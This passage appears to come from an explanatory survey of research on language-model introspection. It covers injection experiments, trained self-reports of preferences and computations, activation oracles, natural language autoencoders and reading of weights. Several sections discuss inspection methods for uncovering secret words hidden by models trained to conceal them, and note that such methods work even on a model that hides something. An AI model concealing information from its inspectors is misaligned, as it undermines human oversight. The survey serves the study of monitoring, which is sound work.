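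They also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. In one, the labels recorded which of two beliefs was stronger inside the model, for example when a text stated that Rome was the capital of France. A simple classifier predicted these labels at least as well as the models did, using only representations of names such as "France" and "Rome" from before the model had processed them in context. In another, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label when the labels no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences. The models had probably been judging the sentences rather than their own internal activity.

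Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found an even starker failure. He altered the internal computation of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything had changed. His controls were sham trials, random disturbances of similar impact, and an observer that saw only the models' output. None of the models answered better than chance, although the information they needed was present inside them. Finding information in a network with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network can report it, just as it doesn't show that the network uses it.

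The injection experiments show that some models' reports can depend on their internal activity under favourable conditions. But a success rate of one in five is far too low for inspecting a model, because even without false alarms, the reports would miss four injections out of five.

### Training models to report their preferences

Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, researchers have tried training models for it directly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, first gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it some new preferences. They invented 100 shoppers, including Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each of them random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. The shopper chose whichever option scored higher on

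score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x measures one attribute and each w is how much the shopper cares about it. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and that the flats are otherwise equal. A flat that measures 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area scores 72 − 8 = 64. One that measures 0.3 and 0.8 scores 24 − 32 = −8, so he takes the first flat.

The models saw 50 choices for each shopper but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then worked out the weights behind each model's own choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state them. For GPT-4o, the stated and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not seen the choices, so common sense can't explain the result.

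Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74. It also rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for new shoppers whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the model, so the training also improved reports of preferences that GPT-4o already had. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

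This accuracy is impressive, but it may not come from introspection. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test for introspection, and that teaching a model to make certain choices might also have taught it to describe them. Outsiders could also see the choices, so a second model shown the same 5,000 might have reported Macbeth's weights equally well. The comparison with an untrained model doesn't rule this out. The researchers also didn't test whether the skill carries over to processes other than weighing attributes.

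### Training models to explain their computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared models and asked about internal mechanisms as well as behaviour. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers, then trained models to give those answers directly.

One type of question was about swapping activity. The target model might be completing "Paris is the capital of" when the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Another type was about hints. The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what would happen without it. The table shows how often each explainer was exactly right about Qwen3-8B:

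| Explainer | Swapped activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training greatly improved Qwen's predictions of whether a hint would affect its answer. Before training, Qwen rarely predicted an effect, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that hints had one about half the time. After training, Qwen also explained itself better than Llama did.

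A third set of questions was about what kinds of text activate a particular feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and Llama 3 8B, a slightly older and nearly identical model, scored 77.0, which is not a meaningful difference. Qwen scored 70.3. Qwen trailed by much more on complete internal states, scoring 21.1 against 49.7 and 49.3 for the two 8B Llamas. Llama 3.1 70B, which is far larger but represents things differently, scored 33.8 even after the researchers had trained a translation between its internal states and the smaller model's.

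Li and colleagues treat this as privileged access. The tie between the two Llamas suggests a slightly different reading, that a model can interpret activity in a format close to its own, even when the activity comes from another model. Song and colleagues' twins also suggest this. This could help an inspector who distrusts a model, because they could train a close relative to explain it.

The explainers could describe features left out of their training. They also described complete internal states fairly well, although they had trained only on individual features. But the researchers trained a separate explainer for each of the three types of question, so these results don't show that a model trained on one type could answer another.

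*Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives better evidence that a model has an advantage over outside models in explaining its own behaviour. The researchers trained a model on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour. Its behaviour shifted during training, and its explanations ended up fitting the new behaviour better than the original behaviour they had trained it to describe. An outside model trained to explain the changed model scored 78.5 per cent, lower than the changed model scored on itself. The model's explanations had somehow become linked to whatever determined its behaviour.

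A model trained to report its internal states may also learn to give the right report without using the state it is supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tries to prevent this by changing internal signals during training so that only reports that follow the signals are correct. Some of the components that detected these artificial changes also helped the model report naturally occurring signals. This makes injection experiments somewhat more relevant to normal operation, but the study doesn't settle whether models without such training have privileged access to their own states.

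### Reading a recording

Researchers can also record a model's internal activity and train a copy of the model to interpret it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with four models in *Activation Oracles*. They inserted the recorded activity into the copy's internal state, in place of a few words of text, and added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the copies, or oracles, on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts and predict nearby words.

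Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on a harder task, using 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word didn't appear in the conversations that Karvonen and colleagues recorded, but the oracle named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method for looking inside the models. The oracle's training had included no secret words or retrained models, so the skill carried over unusually far from what it was trained on.

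An oracle is more like a woman who learns to read her own brain scans than one who introspects, because the model under investigation makes no report. This is partly an advantage for inspection, since the method can work on a model that has learned to hide something. These results don't show how much the oracle benefits from starting as a copy of the model it reads, but Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that it benefits a good deal.

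*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and then answer from that text, in which case it would reveal no more than reading the conversation would. This objection is weaker for the secret words, which were not in the text, but it makes other successes hard to interpret.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions. One model describes a recorded state in English, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

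error = average squared difference between the original and rebuilt states

as small as possible. A description that leaves out something important should make the state harder to rebuild. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, both models begin by learning from summaries of the preceding text that Claude has written.

The main criticism of such descriptions is that they could identify an internal state without saying what is in it, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an early test by Chalnev, in which descriptions from a related method were enough to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple probes were better than the method at classifying the same states. So the descriptions preserved enough to tell the states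 apart, but not everything an investigator might want to know.

These describers carry over reasonably well to retrained copies of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused them on lightly retrained models, and the rebuilt states were noticeably worse only for the largest model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the describers named a retrained model's secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. An inspector who reads descriptions of many positions would therefore have a good chance of seeing the word, but would have to recognise it among many wrong or irrelevant descriptions.

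### Reading the weights

A recording covers only the texts a model has processed, whereas the weights determine what it would do with any text. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model report changes in its own weights. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on many models that had recently been retrained in known ways. Adding the adapter to another retrained model made that model describe how its behaviour had changed. The method does not explain what the model had learned before the retraining.

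Other researchers give a language model a network's weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that language models trained for this task, using a method called Weight Oracles, could simulate small Transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy on new cases, with ordinary code doing part of the calculation. The paper stresses that this does not show that a general-purpose model can understand weights without such training. Simulating a network is also easier than explaining it, as Jonas and Kording found with their processor.

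A model with its own weights file and the ability to run programs could do everything that a human interpretability researcher does, including disabling parts of a copy of itself, tracing circuits and testing its explanations. It would have no privileged access to its workings in doing so, and it would face the same difficulties as anyone else. Other parts of the network can compensate for a part that has been removed, which hides its effect, and several circuits could explain the same behaviour. But other people and models could repeat its experiments, which they can't do with a report based only on introspection.
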